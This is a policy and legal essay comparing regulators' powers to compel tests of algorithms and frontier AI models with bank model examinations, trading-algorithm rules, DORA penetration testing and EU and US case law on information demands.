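Under section 100 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* (2023), Ofcom can require a service to let an authorised person see remotely, in real time, how its systems and algorithms operate, or what a required test produces. It can do this without waiting for the service to disobey an earlier notice. The main restraint is that Ofcom must use the power in proportion to what it needs the information for. The section doesn't contain the stricter kind of rule that firms would prefer, such as allowing compulsory tests only on reasonable suspicion of a breach.

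A typical test might run a platform's moderation software over a fixed collection of posts to see which ones it catches. Ofcom's non-binding *Online Safety Information Powers Guidance* explains how the regulator expects to use its powers. In the accompanying statement, Ofcom said it had added detail on tests, the datasets for them, remote viewing, and the protection of users' privacy and services' security. Ofcom also referred to its "recent experience" of a different power, which concerns information for coroners, but discussed tests in the future tense, which suggests it had ordered few or none by then. It is unclear whether the CMA has ordered a test. Section 69 requires it to send the notice to the recipient but doesn't mention publishing it, so a test could take place without the public hearing of it.

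### Demonstrations compared with experiments

Suppose an authority with a power like section 69 wanted to know how well a frontier model can break into computer networks. It could specify the exercise, the number of attempts and the computing budget, then order the developer to run the test while officials watched the output remotely. This would produce new results on a question the authority had chosen. For a conventional algorithm, such a test would come close to the authority running its own experiment, because a ranking system given the same inputs and settings should produce much the same results whoever runs it, and officials could check the version against the firm's records.

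Who runs the test matters a good deal with a frontier model, because the score depends on how hard the testers try. A notice can easily specify the computing budget, but the rest of that effort is harder to specify. Testers also get more out of a model by rewording instructions, giving it better tools and noticing why an attempt failed. A developer that wants a low score can do none of this and still comply with the notice. Officials observing the test might not be able to tell whether the model is weak or the testers made little effort.

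Like an FTC demand, a notice also has to describe in advance what the authority wants, which makes it poorly suited to exploratory testing. The CMA has some room here, because section 69 lets it specify a category of information instead of each item. It could perhaps require a developer to enter whatever prompts officials send during a two-day session. The developer's staff would do little more than type, so the demonstration would in effect be an experiment. A firm could reasonably object that this was no longer a "specified" test, and a court would have to decide how loose a description can be.

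Leaving the developer in control also has advantages. Its engineers know the model, its weights never leave its machines, and it stays responsible for containing a hacking test, although the accidents of July 2026 show that developers can fail at this. The authority needs fewer specialists and less hardware. A compelled demonstration is a reasonable way to check a claim the developer has published, such as that its model can't complete a certain exercise, but a much poorer way to find an ability that the developer hasn't noticed or doesn't want to find.

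## How do financial supervisors examine banks' and traders' models?

A developer that runs a compulsory test for a regulator has little reason to get the best performance from its model. Banks have had a similar conflict of interest for decades. Large banks use statistical models to estimate how much they could lose, and those estimates help determine how much of their shareholders' money they must hold in reserve. A model that produces low risk estimates therefore saves the bank money. Supervisors send in their own examiners rather than relying on the bank to check its model. The examiners sometimes stay for years, and they have a right to look at nearly everything.

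### Examination as a condition of the licence

Banks need a licence to operate, and licensed banks are subject to examination. In the US, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) licenses and supervises national banks. Under the statute, as given in Counsel Stack's *Appointment of examiners; examination of member banks, State banks, and trust companies*, OCC examiners may make "a thorough examination of all the affairs of the bank" as often as the Comptroller thinks necessary, and may question its officers under oath. The wording does not require suspicion, a stated subject or a judge's approval. The wording goes back to the National Bank Act of 1864, a generation before the first federal antitrust law.

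Banks generally undergo a full on-site examination every 12 to 18 months, according to OCC's *Examinations*. Examiners may also look into a bank's affiliates, meaning companies in the same group. An affiliate that refuses faces a penalty of up to $5,000 a day, which is a small sum for a large group. The more serious threat is that the bank itself may lose its rights and franchises, according to PolicyRisk's *Appointment of Examiners; Examination of Member Banks, State Banks, and Trust Companies*.

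OCC examiners work full time at the biggest and most complex banks, according to the agency's handbook *Large Bank Supervision* (2018). An examiner-in-charge leads each team, and the OCC rotates these leaders partly to keep them objective. In 2013, a team of international regulators that reviewed the OCC at the Comptroller's request went further, urging it to move resident examiners out of the biggest banks, according to American Banker's *Examiners in Residence Should Be Pulled Out of Megabanks*. The 2018 handbook nonetheless kept full-time examiners.

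*Cuomo v. Clearing House Association* (2009) shows how much more access to a bank's records a supervisor has than a litigant. New York's attorney general, who suspected discriminatory lending, could sue the national banks but couldn't demand their records as a supervisor would. A lawsuit has to survive a motion to dismiss and follow the rules on disclosure, and the majority opinion on FindLaw adds that judges can stop "fishing expeditions". Bank examiners can search records without first suspecting a specific violation.

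Justice Thomas, writing for the four dissenters, thought history did not support such a clear distinction. States had long supervised corporations by taking them to court, as when Wisconsin's attorney general sued two railways in the 1870s for overcharging passengers. Both sides agreed that inspecting a bank's books on demand is supervision, and disagreed only about whether suing the bank is too. By that standard, open-ended testing of an AI model looks more like bank examination than collecting evidence for a case.

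### The European Central Bank's review of banks' models

Banks fund their lending partly with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Regulators set minimum capital as a percentage of *risk-weighted assets*, which are loans and other assets adjusted for risk. If the minimum is 8%, a €100 loan with a risk weight of 50% counts as €50, and the bank needs €4 of capital for it. If the weight falls to 25%, the bank needs €2.

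Large banks can get permission to calculate these weights with their own models. A credit model estimates, among other things, the probability that a borrower will default and the share of the loan the bank would then lose. After the financial crisis of 2007–09, supervisors and outsiders worried that banks' models were producing different results for reasons unrelated to risk, and that the models had become too complex for outsiders to tell whether this was happening.

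The European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the euro area's most significant banks, began reviewing these models in 2016. According to the ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021), its teams carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks between 2017 and 2019. They examined nearly all the approved models for trading losses. There were too many credit models to do the same, so the ECB chose those that covered the most lending or seemed to perform worst, which together accounted for about two-thirds of the relevant lending.

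The ECB spent the first year preparing. It published a guide to how it understood the rules and invited comments. It also gave the same data requests and inspection techniques to every inspection team, each of which combined ECB staff, national supervisors and outside experts. After each visit, ECB staff and a national authority that had not taken part generally checked the draft report, so that similar faults led to similar findings. Specialists then compared the finished reports across banks and sometimes added findings that the original team had missed.

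The review produced more than 5,800 findings, about 30% of them severe. For loans to households and small businesses, 95% of the investigations that covered estimates of loss after a default found at least one severe problem with those estimates. For estimates of the probability of default, the figure was 67%. Almost half of the banks whose general practices the ECB reviewed had missing or incomplete rules on documenting their models.

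The ECB followed up on these findings with 253 formal decisions, and 74% of them restricted how a bank could use a model, for example by changing the values that went into it. The ECB estimated that risk-weighted assets would rise by about €275 billion, or 12% of the total that the investigated models covered. Under the 8% minimum capital requirement, that adds €22 billion to the capital banks must hold. The banks' main capital ratio, which compares their best-quality capital with their risk-weighted assets, fell by 0.71 percentage points on average and by 0.51 at the median bank.

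This is good evidence that outside inspectors can find faults that a model's owner has missed or tolerated, since banks are supposed to validate these models themselves. But the €275 billion reflects more than banks' failures to follow the rules. Some findings arose because national supervisors had previously interpreted the same rules differently. The ECB also combined 81 of the investigations with reviews of changes that banks had requested, and the total includes the effect of the changes it approved. The ECB concluded overall that banks could keep using their models.

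The inspectors could also compare a credit model's forecasts with years of bank records showing who defaulted. Large companies rarely default, so the records for loans to them were thin and some banks struggled to find representative data. The ECB responded by restricting many of the models used for those loans. Evaluators of a frontier model would find it even harder to check what a score on a hacking exercise predicts, because nobody has a long record linking such scores to real attacks.

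American supervisors have moved towards lighter supervision of banks' models. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the guidance on models that they had used since 2011. Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), supervisors will not criticise a bank solely for ignoring the guidance, though they can still act on unsafe practices or breaches of law. The agencies also withdrew the examiners' handbook booklet on models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

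The new guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It covers other models that banks buy from suppliers, and acknowledges that a supplier may not give the bank the underlying code, data or method. A bank that pays to use a frontier model through an API is in the same position, so its examiners can't get the model itself from the bank, even though they can see everything the bank has.

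### Trading algorithms and the fight over source code

A trading algorithm decides when to buy and sell without a person approving each order. The EU regulates these programs under MiFID II, a directive on investment services that has applied since January 2018. A firm that trades this way has to notify its national regulator, which can require the firm to describe its strategies, the limits on the system, its main risk controls and how it tests the system. The regulator can ask for more information at any time.

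The firm writes the description, so it could leave out the important part. But high-frequency traders must also keep time-stamped records of all their orders, and firms' transaction reports identify the algorithm behind a trade. An official who suspects a program of manipulating prices can therefore compare the description with what the program did, much as the European Commission judged Google's search engine by its recorded results.

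In 2015 the US derivatives regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), tried to go further by proposing Regulation Automated Trading (Regulation AT). Firms would have had to keep their source code and show it to CFTC staff on request, according to JD Supra's *CFTC Approves Supplemental Proposal*. Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo complained in remarks published by the CFTC that the Justice Department could also see the code, and that neither agency would need a subpoena, a formal demand that the recipient can contest in court.

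In November 2016 the CFTC offered a compromise under which staff could get source code only through a subpoena or a "special call", either of which would need a vote of the commissioners. Mondaq's *CFTC Revises Reg AT Proposal* reported that Timothy Massad, the chairman, argued this was stricter than normal practice, because staff needed neither a subpoena nor a vote to see the records that registered firms have to keep. According to the futures industry's trade association (FIA, 2016), he answered the charge that the CFTC was taking property by saying that officials would only be looking at records and the trader could go on trading.

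Giancarlo voted against the proposal. In *Statement of Dissent by Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo* (2016), he called the regulation well-meaning but thought the source code requirement undid any good it might do. He described the special call as an "end-run-around the subpoena process". According to *CFTC Open Meeting on Supplemental Reg AT Proposal*, a summary by the securities industry group SIFMA, he also wanted rules on returning or destroying the code and objected that nothing stopped staff from passing it to the CFTC's enforcement division.

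Lawyers and firms had other complaints. The law firm Crowell & Moring pointed out in *Flash Crash Fears Subvert Trade Secret Protection of Source Code* (2016) that the proposal gave firms no procedure for disputing a special call. Others feared that hackers would steal code from government servers, according to WilmerHale's *CFTC Revises Proposed Reg AT* (2016).

Both sides accepted that the CFTC could subpoena source code, but they disagreed about whether a firm could challenge the demand before complying. Massad reasonably argued that a regulator can't do its job if it needs a subpoena for every record. But most records become less valuable to rivals as they age, whereas a trading program is valuable only while it stays secret. Giancarlo's worry about the enforcement division is the firm's version of the problem in *Cuomo*, since officials could use a supervisor's easy access to build a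 prosecutor's case.

Giancarlo became the CFTC's chairman in 2017, and in 2020 the commission withdrew Regulation AT and proposed general principles for exchanges in its place. The rule never took effect, so no court decided whether the special call met the constitutional limits on searches.

### Expert reviews at the firm's expense

In the UK, section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 lets financial supervisors order a report from an outside expert, whom the act calls a "skilled person". The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms behave, uses the power when something at a firm worries it or it needs more analysis. The FCA sets the scope of the review and the firm pays. Either the FCA or the firm can appoint the expert, but the FCA must approve the firm's choice.

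The FCA ordered 31 skilled person reviews in the 2025/26 financial year, according to its *Skilled person reports 2025/26*. Twelve were about financial crime and only one was mainly about technology and information management. The 19 reviews completed that year cost £47.6 million, or about £2.5 million each. Through similar reviews, a regulator with a small budget could commission expensive technical work on an AI model without paying for it or competing with AI companies for permanent staff.

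The drawback is that the expert may want to please the firm. The firm made the appointment in 26 of the 31 cases, and 11 consultancies did all the work. Some of them presumably hope to sell other services to the companies they review. The FCA controls the scope, so the firm can't steer the expert away from awkward questions, but the expert may still not press hard on them. US bills that would have licensed private auditors to assess AI developers would have had the same problem.

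### Compulsory attack tests and technology suppliers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires some financial firms to undergo threat-led penetration testing. Skilled testers study the criminals or hostile states most likely to target the firm, then copy their techniques to try to break into the live systems that run its important services. Supervisors choose which firms must be tested, normally at least once every three years.

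The firm proposes which services to test, and the supervisor must approve the scope. The most significant banks must hire outside testers. Other firms may use their own staff if the supervisor agrees, but need outsiders for every third test. The attack lasts at least 12 weeks, and only a few people at the firm know about it, so the test also shows whether the firm's defenders notice. The firm then gives the supervisor a summary of the findings and a plan to fix the weaknesses.

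These tests are the closest equivalent in financial supervision to a compulsory evaluation of a frontier model. They produce new evidence, take weeks, let the testers change their approach as they learn, and could harm the firm's customers. European legislators accepted all of that, but they didn't let officials carry out the attack. The firm hires the testers and remains responsible for containing the risk, while the supervisor controls how ambitious the test is.

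DORA also covers companies that banks depend on but that hold no financial licence. Many banks rent their computing from the same few suppliers, so a failure at one supplier could disrupt much of the financial system. Three EU financial authorities, the European Supervisory Authorities, can designate a supplier as critical. One of them then becomes its "Lead Overseer", according to RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?*. The overseer can demand information, investigate and inspect premises. A supplier that obstructs it risks a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months.

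On 18 November 2025, the European Supervisory Authorities published their first list of critical technology suppliers, which named 19 companies. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains that they started from the registers in which financial firms record their technology contracts. They then applied four criteria, which Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) describes as part of a prescriptive method set out in the law. The criteria are how much damage a supplier's failure would do, how important its financial customers are, how far those customers rely on it for critical functions, and how easily they could replace it.

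Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft are on the list, along with data centre operators and telecommunications companies, according to TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*. OpenAI and Anthropic are not, but they could be added under the criteria if enough banks came to depend on their models. Even then, the overseer would be concerned with whether the service is reliable and secure for banks. It could ask how a developer protects its systems from an outage, but would struggle to justify testing whether the model helps people make weapons.

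Lead Overseers can recommend that a supplier make changes but can't order it to. If the supplier ignores the recommendations, national supervisors can, as a last resort, make banks stop using it. The authorities have power over the supplier because they license its customers. That could work for AI developers too, but only in sectors where the customers need a licence.

### Why banks accept examination, and where it has failed

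Banks accept examiners partly because a licence lets them take deposits and because supervision leads the public to trust them with its savings. AI developers need no such permission to train or sell a model, so a government that wanted to examine them on the same terms would first have to create a licence or other benefit that it could withdraw.

Confidentiality also helps supervisors examine banks. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), an OCC examination report remains the agency's property even when the agency shares a copy with another authority, and a bank generally can't publish its own results without permission. The OCC (2026) explains that disclosure could scare off customers and even cause a bank run. Banks would then hesitate to be open with examiners, and examiners to criticise banks.

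The OCC now thinks secrecy about bank examinations has gone too far. In August 2026 it proposed letting banks share examination findings without permission in six situations, for instance with a merger partner that has signed a confidentiality agreement. It also argued that the current rules make it hard for the public to hold the OCC to account. The case for secrecy is somewhat different for AI. News that a bank is weak can cause it to fail, but reporting that a model is good at hacking doesn't make it better at hacking. The reasons to keep an AI evaluation private are to protect trade secrets and to avoid advertising a dangerous ability to people who might use it.

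Confidentiality rules protect banks' information only if the supervisor's computers are secure. In February 2025 the OCC discovered unauthorized access to its staff's mailboxes, and in April it reported a major incident to Congress, according to the OCC (2025). Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan, BNY Limit Information Sharing With OCC After Hack* (2025) reported that the hackers had spied on more than 100 accounts for over a year. JPMorgan Chase and BNY stopped sending the agency information electronically, and Bank of America reportedly did the same. Citi carried on because it hadn't been emailing classified information, according to Banking Dive.

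The breach largely supports traders' worries about keeping source code on government servers. A similar breach would be even more serious if an agency held a frontier model's weights, because a thief who copied them could run the model indefinitely. A supervisor can avoid much of that risk by working on the firm's own machines, as examiners often do, but it would still need to protect its notes and test results.

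Third, supervision depends on the examiners' skill, which fell short in one of the best-known failures of a bank's risk model. In January 2012, JPMorgan Chase introduced a new model to measure the risk of a large portfolio of credit derivatives traded by its London office. The new model roughly halved the reported risk. The bank's own inquiry later found that a spreadsheet behind the model had divided by a sum instead of an average. The portfolio lost at least $6.2 billion that year.

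The OCC had full-time examiners at the bank. A US Senate subcommittee found in 2013 that the agency had received routine reports showing that the portfolio was breaching its risk limit and that a new model was about to lower the risk figure, but the examiners didn't ask why.

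## What limits do European courts place on these powers?

Many companies that the European Commission investigates under competition law challenge its demands in court. They have less reason to hold back than banks, which rarely sue their examiners because they have to deal with them for years. The cases begin in the General Court in Luxembourg, and the loser can appeal to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, but only on points of law. The judges have mostly sided with the Commission, but they have made it give reasons for its demands.

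European courts rely mainly on two tests. Under the *necessity* test, the Commission may demand only information that it can reasonably expect to help it decide whether a suspected infringement took place. Under the *proportionality* test, the work for the firm and the intrusion into people's private lives must not be excessive for what the investigation needs. Judges apply both tests by comparing the demand with the purpose the Commission gave for it, so they can annul a demand because its purpose is vague, without considering how much work it would require.

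### Stating a purpose

In January 1987 the German chemical company Hoechst, which the Commission suspected of joining a plastics cartel, refused to admit inspectors without a search warrant, and it kept refusing until the spring. In 1989 the Court of Justice ruled that EU law doesn't require a warrant to inspect business premises, but that officials who want to use force must go through the national authorities and respect national safeguards. The Court also recognised a general protection against arbitrary or disproportionate interference by public authorities, and linked it to the Commission's duty to state what it is looking for and why.

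Inspectors don't have to name each file in advance, however. The Court reasoned in *Hoechst* that a right of entry would be useless if officials couldn't look for things they didn't yet know about. An evaluator who tries one prompt after another is also looking for something not yet identified, so the judgment gives some support to exploratory testing. But the judges had existing files in mind, whereas a model generates new output in response to each prompt.

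In *Roquette Frères* (2002), the Court of Justice held that a national judge deciding whether to authorise force may require the Commission to explain its grounds for suspicion, but not to hand over the evidence itself. The Commission must still have real grounds. In 2023 the Court annulled inspections of French supermarket groups because the Commission had not properly recorded the supplier interviews on which it based its suspicions.

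Officials also have to keep to the purpose of the inspection once they are inside. In 2011 they inspected the railway company Deutsche Bahn to find out whether it was giving its own subsidiaries favourable electricity prices. The Commission had briefed them beforehand about a separate complaint over a subsidiary's freight terminals. They found documents on the terminals, and the Commission ordered two more inspections. The Court of Justice annulled both orders in 2015. Inspectors may follow up unrelated evidence they come across by chance, but these officials had been told about the terminals complaint in advance.

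Suppose officials were testing a chatbot because they suspected it of steering shoppers towards its owner's products, but had also been told beforehand to check whether it would help someone make a weapon. A court following *Deutsche Bahn* would probably not treat a worrying answer about weapons as a chance discovery.

Written demands also need a clear purpose. In 2011 the Commission sent the cement maker HeidelbergCement a binding 94-page questionnaire covering many transactions in twelve countries over ten years. The Commission said it suspected trade restrictions, market-sharing, price coordination and related practices in cement and other products. In *HeidelbergCement v Commission* (2016), the Court of Justice of the European Union annulled the Commission's decision because these reasons were too general for the company or a judge to tell whether the answers were necessary. The Court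 requires less detail at the start of an investigation, when officials know little, but the Commission had first inspected the cement industry more than two years earlier.

Clifford Chance's *EC competition law requests for information after the CJEU's Cement judgments* (2016) points out that the judges did not directly fault the burden of the questionnaire. By the time the companies won, the Commission had already closed the investigation, in July 2015, without a decision against any of them, according to White & Case's *Highest EU court strikes down vague and ambiguous information requests*.

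For an AI developer, the kind of purpose the cement ruling requires matters more than the amount of detail. An order under Regulation 1/2003 "to assess the model's capabilities" should fail, however small the test, because it would identify no suspected infringement of competition law. An order to find out whether the model ranks its owner's services above rivals' would identify one, and could be quite demanding. The Commission would also have to be more precise the longer it had been investigating, which would make open-ended testing hard to justify late in a case.

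### Facts and admissions

A company under investigation has no general right to silence in EU competition law. In the leading case, *Orkem* (1989), the Commission suspected a French chemical company of fixing plastics prices. The Court of Justice let the Commission ask factual questions about producers' meetings, such as who attended. It struck out questions that would have made the company acknowledge taking part in an agreement to fix prices or share out sales. Companies must therefore answer factual questions and hand over documents, even if these help to prove the case against them, but the Commission can't force them to admit an infringement.

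Most questions about an evaluation would be factual, such as how many attempts the testers made and how many succeeded. An order to explain why the developer's safeguards were inadequate would be different, because any direct answer would concede that they were. Individuals have more protection than companies. In 2021 the Court of Justice declined to apply the *Orkem* rule to a person facing penalties of a criminal nature for insider dealing, and held that such a person can refuse to give answers that might establish their liability.

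A developer might argue that it can be made to hand over only evidence that already exists, and that creating test results on request would amount to testifying against itself. The American chip designer Qualcomm made a similar argument, based on older judgments that referred to documents "already in existence". The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected it in *Qualcomm, Inc. and Qualcomm Europe, Inc. v European Commission* (2021). The court held that having to produce a new document doesn't automatically breach the right against self-incrimination, and that the company has to show that its answer might involve admitting an infringement.

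### How much work a firm must do

Qualcomm's main complaint was the workload. The Commission suspected it of selling three mobile chipsets below cost to Huawei and ZTE between 2009 and 2011 to drive out its smaller competitor Icera. In March 2017, after Qualcomm had replied to the formal charges, the Commission ordered it to supply detailed price and cost data and threatened a penalty of €580,000 for each day of delay. Qualcomm said it had to find and analyse about 25,000 pages in outside storage. It reported a cost of €3 million or more and thousands of hours of work by fifty employees and sixteen consultants, according to Legal Era's *Qualcomm loses suit against EU Antitrust Regulator's Data demand*.

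In *Qualcomm, Inc. and Qualcomm Europe, Inc. v European Commission* (2019), the General Court of the European Union accepted that complying with the Commission's order for information would take a lot of work, but upheld the order. A heavy workload isn't disproportionate in itself. The judges weigh it against the needs of the investigation, and proving below-cost pricing takes large amounts of data that mostly only the seller has. They gave no weight to the disorder in Qualcomm's archive, because excusing it would encourage companies to keep disorganised records. They also thought a company with Qualcomm's resources could comply in the 10 to 12 weeks it eventually got.

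The General Court also held that the Commission can require a company to assemble its data in a new form, as well as hand over existing documents. The Commission had asked Qualcomm what prices Huawei and ZTE expected to pay if every chipset had qualified for a discount. Qualcomm had to work out some of these prices, which nobody had ever paid. The court allowed the question because the expected price would have affected the customers' choice of supplier.

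A company generally doesn't have to supply documents that it no longer has and had no legal duty to keep, although it must take care to preserve evidence once it receives the Commission's first request. The Commission also can't make a company carry out the investigation for it. Deadlines have to be realistic, because a company can be fined for an incomplete or misleading answer as well as a late one. In the cement investigation, the General Court annulled one company's two-week deadline as too short, according to Mondaq's *General Court confirms validity of Commission's requests for information*. A developer could use the same reasoning to ask for more time for an evaluation, since hurried testers tend to elicit less of what a model can do.

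On appeal, Qualcomm argued that "information" doesn't include calculations and analyses made to the Commission's specifications. It relied on an opinion that Nils Wahl wrote in the HeidelbergCement case as an Advocate General, an adviser who proposes rulings to the judges. Wahl had since become a judge, and he presided over the Court of Justice chamber that heard the appeal. The chamber left the question open because Qualcomm had been free to adapt the Commission's suggested format, so even a mistake about the meaning of "information" would not have changed the outcome.

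### Irrelevant and private material

In 2020 the Commission ordered Facebook, now Meta, to hand over internal documents that contained certain search terms. According to The Irish Times' *Meta loses court battle with European Commission* (2023), the demands covered documents handled by three managers, carried a possible fine of €8 million a day, and included ordinary phrases such as "big question", "for free" and "shut down" as search terms. Meta objected that such terms would capture large amounts of irrelevant and personal material.

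After Meta asked the General Court for interim protection, the Commission set up a virtual data room where a few officials could examine documents containing sensitive personal data, with Meta's lawyers present, before anything went into the case file. The General Court dismissed Meta's challenges in May 2023. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Competition* (2023), Meta had not shown that the search terms went further than necessary or that the data room gave too little protection.

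Meta appealed, objecting among other things to the General Court's view that a document can't be called irrelevant until the search has been run, according to a notice on EUR-Lex. In February 2026 Advocate General Athanasios Rantos advised the Court of Justice to dismiss the appeals. *Advocate General Rantos proposes the dismissal of the appeals by Meta Platforms* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026) explains his view that the Commission doesn't have to show the relevance of each document, and that judges can't assess necessity on numbers alone. His opinion isn't binding, but the judges usually follow such advice, according to *EU court adviser rejects Meta's fight against EU antitrust demands* (Foo, 2026). The European Commission's list of statements on court rulings, which runs from early June 2026 to at least mid-July, doesn't mention a judgment on Meta's appeals, so they may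 well still be pending.

A set of test prompts resembles a list of search terms, because most of the results will be irrelevant and no one knows which ones matter until the test has run. If the Court follows Rantos, a developer would struggle to block a test just because most results would be irrelevant, as long as the test as a whole fitted the stated suspicion.

Two rulings in the summer of 2026 dealt with private devices. The Commission suspected the French media group Vivendi of taking control of its rival Lagardère before their merger was approved, and demanded messages from both companies. According to Clifford Chance's *EU General Court upholds European Commission's sweeping demand for messages* (2026), the demands covered nearly four years and included personal devices that staff had used for work even once. The General Court acknowledged a serious interference with privacy, but upheld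 the demands on 3 June because they were limited to named people, a set period and precise search criteria. It also feared that companies could otherwise put evidence out of reach by keeping it on personal phones, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Competition* (2026). Vivendi (2026) said it would appeal.

The second ruling came from the Court of Justice on 16 July, in three Portuguese cases where the competition authority had seized staff emails with permission from a prosecutor but not a judge. The Court held that EU law allows this for business emails if national law strictly limits the power and judges can fully review its use afterwards. But a court or independent body must first approve access to phones and computers that people also use privately, because their contents can reveal so much about the owner (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Inspections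 by a competition authority*, 2026).

The two rulings are hard to reconcile, but the difference may be that Vivendi and Lagardère were to search the devices themselves and hand over what matched, whereas inspectors who seize a phone can see everything on it. Vivendi's appeal may show whether the Court of Justice accepts that distinction. The Commission has been searching employees' own devices on its own authority, and has said only that it will assess what the July ruling means for this practice.

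For AI developers, these cases matter most when regulators demand chat logs. People tell chatbots about their health, marriages and jobs, so a demand for stored conversations would raise the same concerns as a search of their phones. Testing a model with prompts that officials wrote themselves raises hardly any privacy concerns, unless the model repeats personal details from its training data. Many recent cases concern privacy, but privacy rights do little to restrict evaluations run by regulators.

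### Copies, lawyers and secrets

In 2009, inspectors investigating a power cable cartel copied the hard drives of several employees' laptops at the French company Nexans and took the copies to Brussels to examine. Nexans argued that they should have checked on its premises which files were relevant before copying them. The Court of Justice rejected this argument in 2020, ruling that inspectors may copy data first and then search it for relevant files, so long as they keep only those files. They may also continue the search in Brussels when there is good reason, provided that the company has the same rights there as on its own premises.

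*Nexans* would give the Commission much weaker grounds for copying a model's weights. The Court accepted bulk copying because officials would sort the files and delete what they didn't need, but they would have to keep all of the weights. In a separate dispute, the Chinese scanner maker Nuctech has gone to court over whether inspectors can reach data that a company keeps outside the EU.

Legal privilege is narrow in EU competition cases. Under *AM&S* (1982), it covers only written communications made for the company's defence with an independent lawyer qualified to practise in Europe. In *Akzo Nobel* (2010), the Court of Justice confirmed that it doesn't cover emails with in-house lawyers. An American AI developer therefore can't count on privilege for advice from its in-house lawyers or from outside lawyers qualified only in the United States. Nor could it protect an ordinary safety test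 report by copying in a lawyer.

Trade secrets get even less protection, at least against the Commission. In 1994 the Court of Justice required SEP, a Dutch electricity company, to give the Commission its gas contract with the Norwegian producer Statoil. But the Court also held that the Commission must let SEP object before passing the contract to Dutch officials, because the Dutch state had an interest in a competing gas supplier. Under that approach, a developer couldn't withhold source code just because it was valuable, but could contest its disclosure to others.

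### Can the Commission experiment on a product?

Neither court appears to have decided whether competition law obliges a company to let officials run experiments on its product, or to run experiments for them. The disputes in these cases concerned existing records, or figures that staff could work out from them. The closest precedent, the General Court's Qualcomm judgment, supports arguments on both sides.

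The judges accepted an order to produce hypothetical prices, which helps the Commission. They did so partly because only Qualcomm could supply the data, and likewise only the developer of a closed model can produce its answers. Cost is unlikely to be decisive, since Qualcomm lost despite its €3 million estimate, and a leading AI developer could hardly claim that it couldn't afford to run a few thousand prompts.

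The developer's best reply is that, under *Orkem* and the cases that followed it, a company must disclose "such facts as may be known to it" and documents in its possession. The result of a test that nobody has run is not a known fact or an existing document. Qualcomm's hypothetical prices were at least derived from its accounts, while a model's score on a new test isn't in any record. The developer could also argue that designing and running an experiment to prove a case is the investigator's job. The Commission could avoid this second objection by having its own officials run the test, but the company would then be lending its equipment, which is hard to describe as answering a request for information.

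The Commission could probably defend a modest order under Regulation 1/2003. For example, it might tell a developer to run a fixed list of prompts through a model already on sale and record the answers, to check a stated suspicion that the model disadvantages rivals. The developer's staff would be using something they hold to produce figures that only they can produce, much as Qualcomm's staff did. The Commission could defend weeks of exploratory testing by its officials only if the Court of Justice settled the question it avoided in 2021, and did so very much in the Commission's favour.

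The Commission has a stronger argument where legislation gives it access to algorithms, as the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act do. Its argument is stronger still under the AI Act, which expressly provides for evaluations and has its own safeguards. Disputes would then be about proportionality. The older cases would give a judge little help in deciding whether one more week of testing was excessive, because the courts in those cases measured burdens in pages and staff hours.

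## What limits do US courts place on compelled access?

A company resisting a demand in US courts has several separate arguments, because those courts have no equivalent of Europe's combined test of necessity and proportionality. It can argue that the demand is an unreasonable search (the Fourth Amendment), that it forces the company to speak or punishes it for speaking (the First), that it takes property without payment (the Fifth), or that Congress never gave the agency the power. It can't argue that its answers might incriminate it, because the Supreme Court has held since 1906 that corporations have no privilege against self-incrimination. The *Orkem* argument over admissions, which protects companies in Europe, is therefore unavailable in the US.

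Companies nearly always lose when they challenge an agency's demand for documents in court. No American court appears to have decided whether an agency can make a company let officials operate its product, so arguments about live access to a model have to start from cases on other subjects, such as salt prices and junkyards.

### Subpoenas for records

US courts used to be less deferential to agencies. In 1924 the Supreme Court refused to let the FTC read a year's worth of letters and telegrams between two tobacco companies and their wholesalers. Justice Holmes wrote that the Court would need very explicit language to conclude that Congress had authorised "fishing expeditions into private papers".

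The Supreme Court moved away from that attitude in *Oklahoma Press Publishing Co. v. Walling* (1946). The Labor Department had subpoenaed payroll and other records from newspaper publishers, who argued that the wage laws didn't cover them. The Court held that a subpoena for corporate records is at most a "constructive" search, since no officer enters anywhere or seizes anything. The Fourth Amendment therefore requires only that the agency has authority to investigate, that the records are relevant, and that the demand isn't too vague or too broad. The agency doesn't have to prove first that the law applies to the company, because that is often what it is trying to find out.

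*United States v. Morton Salt* (1950) went further. The FTC had won an order against a group of salt producers over their pricing, and later told them to file detailed reports showing that they were obeying it. The Court upheld the demand and compared the agency to a grand jury, which can investigate because it suspects a violation "or even just because it wants assurance" that there is none. The Court said even "official curiosity" would have been enough.

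*Morton Salt* helps a regulator interested in AI in two ways. The FTC needed no suspicion, so an agency with the right statute wouldn't have to wait for an accident. The salt companies also had to write new reports, which partly answers Qualcomm's argument in Europe that a company need only hand over what already exists. However, the facts in those reports came from the companies' own books.

The burden of complying is also a weak defence. In *FTC v. Texaco* (1977), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, said that a company must show that compliance would unduly disrupt or seriously hinder its normal operations. As in Europe, a leading AI developer would struggle to show that a set of tests would do this.

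The law is largely settled for internal test reports, emails, training logs and datasets, and nearly as settled for source code. In the Regulation AT dispute over trading algorithms, even the opponents accepted that the regulator could subpoena the code.

### Entering the premises

A different line of cases begins with *See v. City of Seattle* (1967), in which the Supreme Court sided with a warehouse owner who was prosecuted for refusing to let a fire inspector in without a warrant. The Court held that officials need a warrant to enter the parts of a business that aren't open to the public if the owner objects. It contrasted this with subpoenas, which it said must be limited in scope, relevant in purpose and "specific in directive", and which the recipient can challenge before facing any penalty.

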